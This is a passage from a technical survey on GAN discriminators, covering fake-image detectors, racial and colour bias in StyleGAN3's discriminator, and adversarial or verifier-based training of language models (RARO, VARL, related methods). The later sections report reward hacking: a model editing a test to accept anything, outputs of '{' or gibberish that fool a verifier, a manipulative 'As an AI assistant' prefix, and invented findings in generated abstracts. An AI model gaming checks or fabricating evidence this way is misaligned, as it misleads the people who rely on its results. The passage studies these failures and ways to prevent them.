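Exact copies almost never occur, so Arora and Zhang looked for images that a person would call the same. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and they inspected those pairs by eye. They tested DCGAN, an early image GAN, trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Samples of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, and samples of 640 contained one 90% of the time. Squaring 400 gives an estimate of 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. (The formula itself gives about 115,000.) For ALI, a GAN whose discriminator also receives the noise behind each image, finding duplicates required samples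 of about 1,000, which implies a million distinct faces.

The variety also differed between kinds of image. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, produced duplicates in samples of 50 cars or 50 frogs, which suggests it could generate about 2,500 distinct images of each. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, it took samples of 500 to find duplicates. The duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generator had not simply memorised its data. When Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator and left the other settings alone, the estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off, much as the theorem suggests.

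The birthday test can underestimate variety. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself would show a duplicate within about 20 samples, though repeating one image that often would itself be a fault. The test also needs sharp images. A trial on bedroom pictures was inconclusive because 43 of 900 shared the same corrupted noise pattern, while the closest clean pairs did not look alike. All of these GANs date from 2017 or earlier. R3GAN's coverage of all 1,000 digit combinations suggests that newer losses do better, but Huang and colleagues did not run the birthday test on it.

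### Fakes from another generator

A discriminator trains on real images and one generator's fakes, so its scores have a clear meaning only for images that could come from one of those two sources. For any other image, the formula for the optimal discriminator, D∗, becomes 0 divided by 0, and the score depends on how the network happens to respond to unfamiliar input.

*Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators* (Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues, 2021) tested whether discriminators taken from GANs could recognise deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of people. The discriminators did poorly on videos from unknown sources, even when several of them voted together.

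Most other evidence comes from detectors, classifiers that learn to separate real images from a fixed collection of fakes. A detector has the same task as a discriminator, except that the generator does not adapt to it. *Securing Deep Generative Models with Universal Adversarial Signature* (2023) reports tests of detectors on faces generated by two diffusion models and the GAN StyleGAN2. A detector trained on all three classified at least 99.7% of the images correctly. When one generator was left out of the training data, accuracy on its images fell to between 49.8% and 51.6%, about the same as guessing.

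Related generators share some flaws. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), a detector trained on one GAN's images worked well on other GANs, but it labelled most fakes from other kinds of model as real, and its accuracy on some diffusion models was only 50 to 55%. The errors went in one direction, which suggests that the detector had learned the traces of one family of generators and classified any image without them as real.

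Detectors also do poorly on images from 2025 and 2026 generators that they weren't trained on. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on scientific diagrams and charts. One detector, Effort, trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 97.57% on that model's figures and 28.40% on figures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected images from 26 recent generators and ran 15 published detectors on them without retraining. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, and 12 of the 15 caught fewer than 12% of the fakes. They then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the new collection, half of them real.

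| Detector | Real images correct, before retraining | Fakes correct, before | Real images correct, after | Fakes correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99.3% | 0.1% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| LTD | 96.3% | 3.7% | 76.4% | 97.8% |
| CNND | 96.2% | 9.4% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| UnivFD | 54.8% | 50.9% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| BSF | 99.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 75.8% |

AIDE's recovery after retraining shows that the new fakes contain detectable traces, and that a network that had missed nearly all of them could learn to find them. Because the retraining data included all 26 generators, the right-hand columns don't show how the detectors would do on a new one. BSF caught more fakes after retraining mainly because it called images fake more readily, including most real photographs.

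Detection can transfer to newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) introduced a detector named FOX and tested it on 14 generators newer than the images its developers used to choose its final version. Its average AUC was 93.4, compared with 88.8 for the best older method, retrained on the same data. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real image, so 50 is guessing. A detector with a high AUC can still be inaccurate if its cutoff is in the wrong place. A bad cutoff does not explain the weak results in Ding and colleagues' test, though, because before retraining none of those detectors scored above 59.2 on a ranking measure where guessing scores about 50.

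### What StyleGAN3's discriminator scores highly

A discriminator may also misjudge the images it trained on. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied StyleGAN3, a face generator that Nvidia released with its trained discriminator. It was trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces from Flickr. The researchers ran all of these photographs through the discriminator and sorted them by score. Because every photograph was real, an ideal discriminator would not have scored one kind of face higher than another.

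The highest-scoring photographs were bright and the lowest-scoring ones were all dark. Grissom and colleagues calculated each photograph's luminance, a weighted average of its red, green and blue values in which green counts most. Scores rose linearly with luminance, even at levels that few training photographs reach. Redder photographs also scored higher. Many of the top 100 images showed pink hair, although it is uncommon in FFHQ, and the few photographs with the reddest average colour scored exceptionally high. In a regression on the three colours, red had a strong positive effect, blue a weaker positive effect, and green a negative effect.

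Faces with lighter skin also tended to score higher. Grissom and colleagues asked 300 people to judge the race of faces sampled from the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring images, and they define race as what viewers perceive. The top 100 were 74% White and included no Black faces. Black faces were the largest group in the bottom 100.

In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), raters labeled 1,000 random FFHQ photographs and found that 69% showed white people, 4% Black people and 27% others. The 74% white share of the top 100 is therefore close to what chance would give. Chance is a poor explanation for the absence of Black faces there, since only about 1.7% of random sets of 100 photographs would include none. It is an even worse explanation for the bottom 100, where Black people were the largest group despite making up about 4%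 of the data.

Dark photographs and dark skin are hard to separate in FFHQ, which also contains few Black faces. Grissom and colleagues therefore assembled a second set of 1,043 faces from Google Image Search, with at least 50 images for each combination of gender, hair length and race (Asian, Black or white). Paid raters labelled each face. The team dropped images for which fewer than two-thirds of raters agreed on race and cropped the rest to the face.

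Among men, white men with short hair scored highest. Long hair lowered men's scores in all three groups, though least for Asian men. Long-haired Black men had the lowest scores of any group. Hair length made no substantial difference for Asian and white women, but Black women with long hair scored lower than those with short hair. Similarly, in a regression on the raters' judgments, long hair and dark skin had the most negative effects, and a face that raters considered typically European had a positive effect.

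The second set removes the imbalance in numbers, but other confounds remain. The searches for Black men included the term "locs", so some of the difference may come from the hairstyle. Race, skin tone and colour also vary together. When Grissom and colleagues fitted decision trees to a balanced subset of the data, the first and most informative split was on redness. The ratings of skin tone and of African or European appearance appeared only at lower levels, so colour accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

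### Which effects the training data can explain

The discriminator's scores only partly follow how common each kind of photograph is in FFHQ. Black faces score low, and Black people make up only 4% of the photographs, but scores also keep rising towards luminance levels and colours that are rare in the dataset. Whether rarity explains the low scores of long-haired men is unclear, because Grissom and colleagues did not count hair lengths in FFHQ. They suggest that long hair may hide the outline of the face. They had expected short hair to lower scores instead, because earlier work had found that these generators most often produce white women.

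However, a good discriminator's score depends on the density ratio, which compares how common a kind of image is in the training data with how common it is in the generator's output. A rare kind of image can therefore deserve a high score if the generator produces it even more rarely. Pink hair might score well because StyleGAN3 seldom generates it. Grissom and colleagues compared the scores with the training photographs but not with the generator's output, so this explanation remains untested.

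Someone who used these scores to pick out fakes would wrongly reject genuine photographs of long-haired Black men more often than those of short-haired white men. Human checkers may err in the same direction. Maluleke and colleagues showed raters pairs of real photographs, one of a Black person and one of a white person, and asked which was more likely to be fake. The raters picked the photograph of the Black person 55.2% of the time. The photographs may have differed in quality, which could partly explain the result.

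### Whether the generator inherits the bias

Grissom and colleagues infer that a biased discriminator produces a biased generator, because the generator learns to make whatever the discriminator scores highly. This is plausible if the discriminator's preference is fixed. If it always scores brighter faces higher, the generator can raise its score by brightening its faces, even when its output already matches the data.

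Low scores for Black faces could instead be part of a correction. A near-optimal discriminator's score depends on the ratio of real to generated density, so a group gets a low score when the generator produces it too often, and the resulting gradient moves the generator back towards the real proportions. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, so the evidence has to come from what face generators produce.

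For *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020), Jain, Olmo and colleagues collected 17,245 small portraits of engineering professors at American universities, a group with few women or people of colour. They trained two GANs on the portraits, DCGAN and the more advanced ProGAN. Raters then judged 150 faces generated by each GAN and 50 of the original portraits. Maluleke and colleagues did a similar test with StyleGAN2-ADA, a close relative of StyleGAN3, on the FFHQ face dataset.

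| Generator | Group, as raters perceived it | Share of training data | Share of generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Feminine features | 20% | 6.67% |
| DCGAN | Non-white skin | 24% | 1.33% |
| ProGAN | Non-white skin | 24% | 11.33% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | Black | 4% | 4% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, truncated | Black | 4% | 0% |

DCGAN sharply reduced the shares of both minorities, female and non-white faces. ProGAN roughly halved the share of non-white faces but showed no similar drop for female faces. Jain and colleagues attribute the losses to mode collapse, in which the discriminator is rarely shown a minority face, so the generator gets little training in producing one. Raters also agreed less about DCGAN's few female and non-white faces, which suggests that those images were worse.

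StyleGAN2-ADA kept the proportions of its training data. Maluleke and colleagues also trained it on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black and the rest white, and each time the generated proportions matched within the margin of error. The loss in the last row came from truncation, a common technique that is applied after training and doesn't involve the discriminator. It pulls each list of random numbers towards the average before the generator uses it, which makes the faces more uniform and, in raters' eyes, more realistic. Truncation favours whichever group is in the majority, so it raised the share of Black faces when the training set was 80% Black.

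Generators also slightly change how often other attributes appear. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained several generators on CelebA and used a classifier to count 40 attributes, such as glasses or wavy hair, in real and generated faces. For their large diffusion model, which has no discriminator, the average shift was 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes and 3.25 points for attributes that vary by degree. The shifts were considerably larger for BigGAN, a GAN with similar image quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mode collapse may be the reason, but a small diffusion model shifted about as much as BigGAN, so the effect can occur without a discriminator. The measurement is also sensitive to slight changes in the images, because many faces lie close to the classifier's dividing line between "young" and "not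 young" and a small change can move many of them across it.

GANs can therefore amplify an imbalance, but the tested model most closely related to StyleGAN3 preserved the racial proportions of its training data. Proportions also miss some changes, since a generator could keep the right share of Black faces while making them lighter or less detailed. None of these studies compared a discriminator's scores with the output of the generator it trained. Grissom and colleagues examined one trained network and suggest testing other models, starting conditions and training data next. Another training run of StyleGAN3 might produce a discriminator with different biases.

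## Language models trained to fool a learned discriminator

An image generator learns from a gradient that passes back through the discriminator, but with text the gradient can't pass back through the choice of words. An image is a list of numbers, so if a slightly brighter pixel would raise the discriminator's score, training can make that pixel brighter. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random. Suppose it gives "March" a probability of 0.7 and "August" 0.3, and draws "March". A small change to its parameters might move the probabilities to 0.699 and 0.301, but the sentence would still contain "March" and its score would stay the same.

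Reinforcement learning gets round this because it needs only the score. In adversarial imitation learning, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains, the generator receives a reward for confusing the discriminator. Suppose the discriminator gives the sentence with "March" 0.2 and the one with "August" 0.9. The generator's average score is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.41. The two scores are fixed, but the average depends on the probabilities, and those change smoothly with the parameters. Its gradient is

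gradient of the average score = average of (score × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled text)

The computer can estimate the right-hand side from samples alone. In GRPO, the version that all the language-model methods below use, the generator writes several answers to one question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.35, so only the first becomes more likely. This signal carries much less information than the one an image generator gets, because the model receives one number for an answer that may run to thousands of words, while an image generator receives a slope for every pixel.

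### Learning from an expert's behaviour

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed this approach for simulated robots. The learner has recordings of an expert but never receives a score for the task. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, trains the learner to repeat what the expert did in each recorded situation. It tends to need a lot of data because a small mistake can take the learner into situations the expert never met, where it makes more mistakes.

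In Ho and Ermon's method, the learner acts in the simulator, and a discriminator estimates whether each pair of situation and action came from the learner or the expert. Reinforcement learning then trains the learner to take actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. With an ideal discriminator, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions of situations and actions, a measure that also appears in the theory of GANs.

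Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine control tasks. On the most complex, which involved moving a simulated human body, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On a reaching task, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations.

The experts were programs that Ho and Ermon trained on the true score for each task, so close imitation guaranteed good performance. The discriminator didn't need a description of the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* points out that the reward learned this way may not correspond to the true one, even though it is good enough for matching the expert.

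### RARO: which answer is the expert's?

In November 2025, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, applied adversarial imitation to language models that reason before they answer. Their method, RARO, needs a set of questions with expert answers, but no expert reasoning and no program that checks correctness. The generator writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The discriminator, which the paper calls a "relativistic critic", receives the question, the expert's answer and the generated answer. It writes out reasoning of its own and then picks one of the two answers or declares a tie. The rewards are

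discriminator's reward = 1 if it picks the expert's answer, τ_d if it declares a tie, 0 otherwise

generator's reward = 1 if the discriminator picks the generated answer, τ_g if it declares a tie, 0 otherwise

In the mathematical experiments, the reward for a tie was 0.55 for the discriminator (τ_d) and 0.6 for the generator (τ_g). The discriminator therefore does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. If the two answers are equally good, guessing would get it only 0.5 on average. A tie also gives the generator a steady 0.6 for matching the expert, whereas guesses would give it 1 or 0 at random. After about 150 training steps, the discriminator settled into declaring ties about 70% of the time.

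A single language model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. This saves memory, and a training step took only 15% to 32% longer than in ordinary RLVR. Half of the discriminator's comparisons use current answers, and the other half use answers from a replay buffer, which stores all earlier ones. The buffer counters the forgetting that lets a GAN's generator go back to outputs that used to fool the discriminator.

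Cai and colleagues first tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and took the expert answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. The model solved 2.0% of the test puzzles before training and 54.4% after RARO, compared with 57.7% after RLVR with a true verifier and 40.7% after plain imitation of the expert answers. After RARO training, the model tried one combination after another. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it rejected 19 attempts before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)).

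DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. Checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem.

| DeepMath accuracy | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| Imitation of expert answers | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| Best other method without a verifier | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| RARO | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
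| RLVR with a true verifier | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

The method in the third row rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the model itself. RARO beat it at every model size, by a margin that grew from 3.6 to 8.2 points. But on DeepMath, RARO achieved only 55% to 60% of RLVR's improvement, compared with 94% on Countdown. This is consistent with DeepMath answers being harder to check, although the two tasks differ in other ways too.

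Poems have no correct answer, so Cai and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare each generated poem with a published human poem. RARO's largest model won 25.0% of these comparisons, while the best alternative of the same size won 5.9%. Training was less stable than on mathematics, and the rewards for both roles rose and fell.

The team then removed one component at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

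| Component removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Shared model for both roles | 39.4% |
| Tie option | 38.6% |
| Comparison with the expert's answer | 36.9% |
| Discriminator's written reasoning | 35.9% |
| Replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the small loss from using separate models may be noise. Removing the replay buffer or the written reasoning eliminated nearly all of RARO's advantage over plain imitation, which reached 35.7%. Without the buffer, the generator cycled through earlier ways of fooling the discriminator, whose reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the discriminator eventually called everything a tie. The discriminator also called everything a tie without written reasoning, so the generator had nothing to learn from.

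### A tournament between generated answers

Cai and colleagues also used the discriminator after training, to choose among several answers to the same question. The generator writes 16 answers to a DeepMath problem, and the discriminator compares them in pairs, voting four times on each pair. The winners are paired again in each round until one answer remains, which becomes the model's final answer.

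The discriminator was trained only on pairs that included an expert's answer, but all 16 answers in the tournament come from the generator. The tournament therefore works only if the discriminator has learned something about which answers are right, and not just how to pick out the expert's.

| Model size | One answer | Winner of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.6% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion | 47.5% | 57.9% |
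| 7 billion | 57.8% | 68.4% |

Choosing at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average, so the discriminator's gain of 10 to 12 points shows that it favours correct answers. On Countdown, where checking is easy, the same procedure raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%. This is much better than GAN theory would suggest for a discriminator at the end of training, but RARO's generator had not matched the experts, so its discriminator still had plenty of errors to find.

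It is less clear how close the discriminator comes to a perfect checker. The paper's main text compares its gains with those of an RLVR model using "the same TTS strategy" (TTS is test-time scaling, or spending more computing on each answer). However, the caption of the table with the RLVR results describes a choice made with access to the correct answers, which counts a question as solved if any of the 16 attempts is right. The RLVR figures, 66.1%, 75.8% and 76.9%, would then be the most any checker could achieve with that model's answers. Cai and colleagues don't report the same limit for RARO's own answers, so we can't tell how often RARO produced a correct answer that the discriminator failed to choose.

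Some of the benefit may also have little to do with adversarial training. In settings the paper describes as identical, the untrained model with 3 billion parameters improved from 39.4% to 49.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate expert answers with added explanations improved from 48.6% to 58.4%. Unless RARO's discriminator also picked the winners for these models, an ordinary language model can produce a similar gain by reasoning about two answers.

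### VARL: correct and also human-like

In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a discriminator with a correctness check in a method called VARL. Its reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output came from the demonstrations. A program with a D of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.8 if it passes its tests and nothing if it fails. Since the discriminator affects the reward only when the output passes, the only generated outputs it trains on are those that pass. It is a separate copy of the language model with a classifier added, and it doesn't write out any reasoning.

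Using the probability D itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1. If the reward were the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), it would be negative whenever D is below one half. A correct answer with a D of 0.27 would then earn about −1, less than the 0 for a wrong answer, so the generator could gain by failing the check.

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human correction. VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR. The RLVR model often rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while the VARL model's changes were about as small as the human ones. In one example, the program stored the result of Python's sort command, which returns nothing, and used the symbol ^ for powers, where Python requires **. The VARL model corrected both errors and changed nothing else. The model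 trained by imitation corrected only the powers, and the RLVR model wrote a new program that was also wrong.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's score alone. The model learned to make small edits but did not fix more programs. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct programs, its score would have worked as a verifier and accuracy should have risen. This is strong evidence that a discriminator can learn how experts' work looks without learning what makes it correct.

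For stories, the check was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each generated story with a human one. The generator passed if Gemini chose its story. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results. VARL raised the share of wins against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR won slightly more often, but its stories were much less varied, and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

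VARL's story discriminator received Gemini's summaries of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality instead of the story itself. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories grew and shrank to match the length the discriminator currently favored, and Gemini preferred fewer of them. The summaries removed that shortcut, but a person had to decide beforehand which properties to compare.

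### A test that the model can edit

Damani and colleagues also studied reward hacking, using a version of Countdown in which the model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The model should leave the test alone, but it can pass by changing the test to accept anything. The training reward is based on the returned test, while a separate evaluation uses the original.

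The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained such a hack. The usual method first trains a model to imitate the demonstrations and then applies RLVR, often with a penalty for moving too far from the imitating model. Damani and colleagues tried this without the penalty and with it at two strengths, and hacking stayed above 96% each time. With VARL, hacking fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as for a model trained with the original test.

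Around step 30 of VARL's training, hacking briefly rose, then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks were common, the discriminator learned to treat them as a sign of generated output, which lowered their reward. The formula for an ideal discriminator shows how this could work. If h is the share of hacks among the generator's passing outputs, a hack scores 0.1/(0.1 + h) and an honest solution scores 0.9/(0.9 + 1 − h).

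| Hacks among passing outputs | Score of a hack | Score of an honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The ideal discriminator favours hacks until the generator produces them as often as the demonstrations do, 10% of the time, and penalises them above that rate. This explains why hacking rose and then fell, but not why it ended as low as 1%, since the ideal discriminator would push it back up towards 10%. The replay buffer may explain the difference, though the paper doesn't test this. Half of the generated examples used to train the discriminator were sampled from everything the generator had produced so far, so hacks from the early burst would have stayed in the training data.

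When Damani and colleagues added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a hack still earned a full point for passing the test, and the results on this task were much worse. They caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking. It depends on demonstrations that mostly show the intended behaviour, and if most of o4-mini's examples had been hacks, the discriminator would have favoured hacking.

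### Why some discriminators learned correctness

RARO's discriminator raised accuracy without a verifier, but VARL's discriminator, used alone, failed on bug fixing and did not meaningfully improve results on the puzzle with the editable test. Several differences between the methods might explain this.

One possible explanation is how much expert answers differ from generated ones in ways other than correctness. In RARO's mathematical tasks, an answer is a number or a short expression, so there is little style to detect. The expert answers are also correct, and RARO prompts the discriminator to decide which answer is correct, so picking the expert's answer is almost the same as picking the right one. The demonstrations therefore bring ground truth into the loop. A bug fix is a whole program, in which one wrong character may be much harder to notice than a large rewrite. Damani and colleagues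 suggest, but did not test, a similar explanation for their own result, that the size of an edit is visible in the demonstrations while correctness is only implicit.

Written reasoning could matter too. One of RARO's discriminators computed an integral and chose the answer that matched its result, whereas VARL's classifier judges a program without writing out any reasoning. Cai and colleagues' experiment without written reasoning supports this explanation within RARO.

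A newer method, however, shows that a discriminator can work without written reasoning. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, published in October 2026, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues trained generators using only a discriminator's score. The discriminator, which they call a "judge", examines one answer at a time and outputs a single letter. They varied the judge's size while keeping the generator the same.

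| Task | Smaller discriminator | Larger discriminator | RLVR | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 86.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 94.9% (4 billion) | 93.8% | 0.5% |
| Countdown with an editable test | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Chemical formula from a molecule's structure | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) | 67.9% | 94.5% |

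With a large enough discriminator, this training matched or beat RLVR on all three tasks, though the adversarial runs lasted longer. Imitation was best on the chemical task. On Countdown, runs with small discriminators levelled off or got worse, while the run with the largest took about 4,000 steps to overtake RLVR. VARL's run on its version of the puzzle lasted only about 117 steps, judging by its batch size and single pass through the data. VARL may therefore have failed because its discriminator was too small or its training too short.

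The comparison still doesn't isolate them, because Bou and colleagues also used newer models and demonstrations without hacks. Their Countdown discriminator received only the arithmetic expression, the rules of the puzzle and a note on whether the test file had changed, which removed most superficial differences. None of the three teams trained a larger or reasoning discriminator on VARL's bug-fixing task, so any explanation of that result is conjecture.

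On multiplication, the discriminator's accuracy at telling generated answers from reference answers fell close to 50% as the generator improved. It still gave higher scores to answers that were numerically closer to the true product, which GAN theory would not lead one to expect. A discriminator that can barely tell whether an average answer was generated may therefore still rank the remaining mistakes usefully.

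Bou and colleagues also trained a generator to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD tried to pick out the fake from a real abstract and a generated one. They wrongly picked the real one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before the adversarial training. For abstracts by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, they did so 21% to 37% of the time. After the adversarial training, the generated abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, which the generator must have invented because it had none to report. Real abstracts often contain such findings, and the discriminator could not check them, so inventing them made the text more convincing.

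In a related experiment, a fixed judge did worse than a discriminator that kept training. Bou and colleagues rewarded a generator whenever Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook its abstract for a real biomedical one. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The fixed judge could not learn to treat a repeated topic as a sign of generated text. With a discriminator that could learn from the repetition, the generator learned to write about biomedicine and kept its variety.

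### Judging the reasoning slice by slice

The discriminators in RARO and VARL aren't given the generator's reasoning, so the generator isn't penalized for a wrong argument that reaches the right answer. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the discriminator to the reasoning. They cut the reasoning into slices, each ending where a new step begins or once it reaches 320 tokens (words or pieces of words). The discriminator classifies each slice as sound or unsound. The generator's reward is the fraction of slices classified as sound, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. If seven of ten slices are classified as sound, the reward is 1.7 with a correct answer and 0.7 with a wrong one.

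The usual GAN objective rewards the discriminator for telling generated slices from slices of reference reasoning. A second reward, with half the weight, is for verdicts that match whether the final answer was right. This second reward is tied directly to ground truth, but it is noisy because a solution can reach the right answer despite a faulty step, or the wrong answer despite many sound ones. Before adversarial training begins, the discriminator also learns from example verdicts by o4-mini.

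Liu and colleagues trained two models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the Qwen-based model's score rose from 54.0% to 61.3% and the Llama-based model's from 43.7% to 53.7%. On the 2025 contest, the Qwen-based model's score rose from 38.0% to 44.3% and the Llama-based model's from 30.3% to 36.2%. The team also used the Qwen-based model to test how much each part of the method contributed.

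| Training of the Qwen model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3% |
| Plus an untuned language model as a fixed checker | 56.7% |
| Plus a fixed discriminator tuned on o4-mini's verdicts | 58.6% |
| Plus a discriminator that keeps learning from final answers | 59.4% |
| Plus a discriminator that keeps learning from the GAN objective | 60.2% |
| Plus a discriminator that keeps learning from both | 61.3% |

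The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.0 points. Training with a fixed discriminator accounted for 2.3 of those points, so slightly less than half of the gain came from better slice judgments before any adversarial training. Adding the GAN objective to the version that learned only from final answers raised its score by 1.9 points. The AIME 2024 benchmark has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two are small, even though Liu and colleagues averaged 30 runs.

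They also removed the reward for the final answer and stopped the generator after three slices of reasoning, so it learned only from the discriminator's judgments of those slices. This version reached 57.7% after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours for ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike VARL's discriminator on bug fixing, this one improved accuracy by itself, though it had first learned from o4-mini to recognize sound steps.

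The discriminator also explains its verdicts, which makes it partly a critic. In one example, the generator was searching for numbers that are the difference of two positive square numbers, and it proposed that every multiple of 4 qualifies. The discriminator correctly rejected the slice and gave 4 as a counterexample. But its explanation also included the claim that the rule fails whenever a quarter of the number is the square of a prime, which is false because 16 is 4 × 2² and also 25 − 9. The discriminator's reward depends on its verdicts and not on its explanations, so training does not penalise errors like this one.

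## Training a generator and a verifier together

RARO and VARL train a discriminator to recognise an expert's work. Developers can instead train a verifier to judge whether answers are correct, rewarding it whenever its verdict is right. The generator and verifier then mostly cooperate, because a more accurate verifier gives the generator more accurate rewards. Developers have used answer keys, majority votes and reference solutions to decide whether each verdict is right, and the choice limits which errors the verifier can learn to catch.

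### How a generator exploits a frozen verifier

The simplest arrangement is to train the verifier first and freeze it while the generator learns. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested this on mathematics problems with known answers. A program that compares each answer with the key almost never accepts a wrong one, but it rejects about 14% of right ones, for example because they use different units. The team therefore added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck every rejected answer against the key. A generator trained with both verifiers averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, versus 55.0% for one trained with the program alone.

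The team then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. Among answers the program had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Yet training with this more accurate verifier gave worse results. After about 450 iterations, the generator's reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's grades for samples of its answers did not, and they later fell steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted even though its prompt included the correct answer. The generator's best score in this run was 55.6%, barely higher than with the program alone.

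Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers directly. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35.0% of wrong answers that began with phrases such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. The original model was therefore exploitable too, and the team suspects the generator was too weak to find its weaknesses. The verifier xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, resisted nearly all of these attacks. When the team trained a generator against xVerify, the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. RARO's discriminator failed without written reasoning, but such reasoning may also give a generator more to manipulate.

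GPT-4o's grades are only another model's judgments, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A generator explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by citing some of the request's ten features, and the program can identify which features determined the decision. The generator was trained on rewards from a flawed verifier, which checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize superfluous ones. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation, the generator cited eight features when three were enough. Training on the true reward instead raised that reward to 0.871.

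According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the generator can learn to trigger the errors. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts, and at random accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier, so learning slows, but right answers still get more reward. By contrast, in one experiment in the survey, a verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The generator ended up with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier.

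A frozen verifier can also become less effective as the generator improves, even if the generator doesn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Stronger generators make more plausible mistakes, so a verifier trained on an earlier generator's mistakes may be of little use against a later one.

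### RL Tango: an answer key trains the verifier

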